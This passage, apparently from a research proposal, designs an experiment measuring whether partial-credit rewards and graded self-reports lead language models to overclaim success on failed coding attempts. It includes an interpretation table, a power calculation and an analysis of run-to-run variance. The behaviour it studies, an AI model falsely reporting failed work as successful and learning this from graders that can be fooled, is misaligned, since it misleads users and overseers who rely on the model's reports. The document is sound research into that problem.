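The four versions will probably reach different success rates, which would also change how obvious their failures are. The researchers should therefore compare checkpoints with the same rate of full success, such as 30 percent, and choose them on separate tasks before reading any reports. They should also compare the versions after equal amounts of training. Every model should rate a shared set of programs as well as its own.

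The main outcome is the overclaiming rate among failed attempts. The researchers should write down in advance what each result would mean.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Partial credit raises overclaiming when reports are not graded, and ratings of the shared programs stay the same | Training reinforces claims of success attached to half-right work |
| Grading reports raises overclaiming under both rewards | Graders that can be fooled teach false claims, with or without partial credit |
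| Partial credit raises stated confidence in the shared programs | Confidence follows the expected reward |
| The margin of error rules out a 10-point rise from partial credit | Partial credit is not a major cause for this model and these tasks |

To detect a rise in overclaiming from p₁ = 0.30 to p₂ = 0.40, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, the number of failed attempts needed in each arm is

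[1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p is the average of the two rates. This gives about 356. If 30 percent of attempts succeed, each arm needs about 510 attempts to produce that many failures. Testing whether partial credit has a larger effect when reports are graded takes about twice as many per arm, even if the difference between the two effects is a full 10 points.

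The formula treats attempts as independent, but random variation in a training run affects every attempt from the resulting model. If overclaiming rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a comparison of two runs has a standard error of at least 7 points, no matter how many attempts the researchers collect. About six runs per arm, each with 356 failed attempts, would give 80 percent power.

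None of these studies measured how much overclaiming varies between runs, so a pilot should measure this first. The variation in success rates is only a rough guide. Verma reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.0 points for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on code, and no more than about half a point for a larger one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between three fine-tuning runs exceeded the effect of every tested change to the data or method.

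Three runs per method is common practice. *MLToolBench* (2026) started three runs from the same checkpoint and tested the final version of each, without choosing among them by test results. *SD-Search* (2026) used five runs and still called that a modest sample.

The analysis should treat each run as one observation. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) does this by averaging the results within each of ten runs and calculating the uncertainty from the ten averages. The runs in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours each on four high-end processors. At that scale, six runs in each of four arms, or 24 in total, would take about three days on a machine with four such processors.
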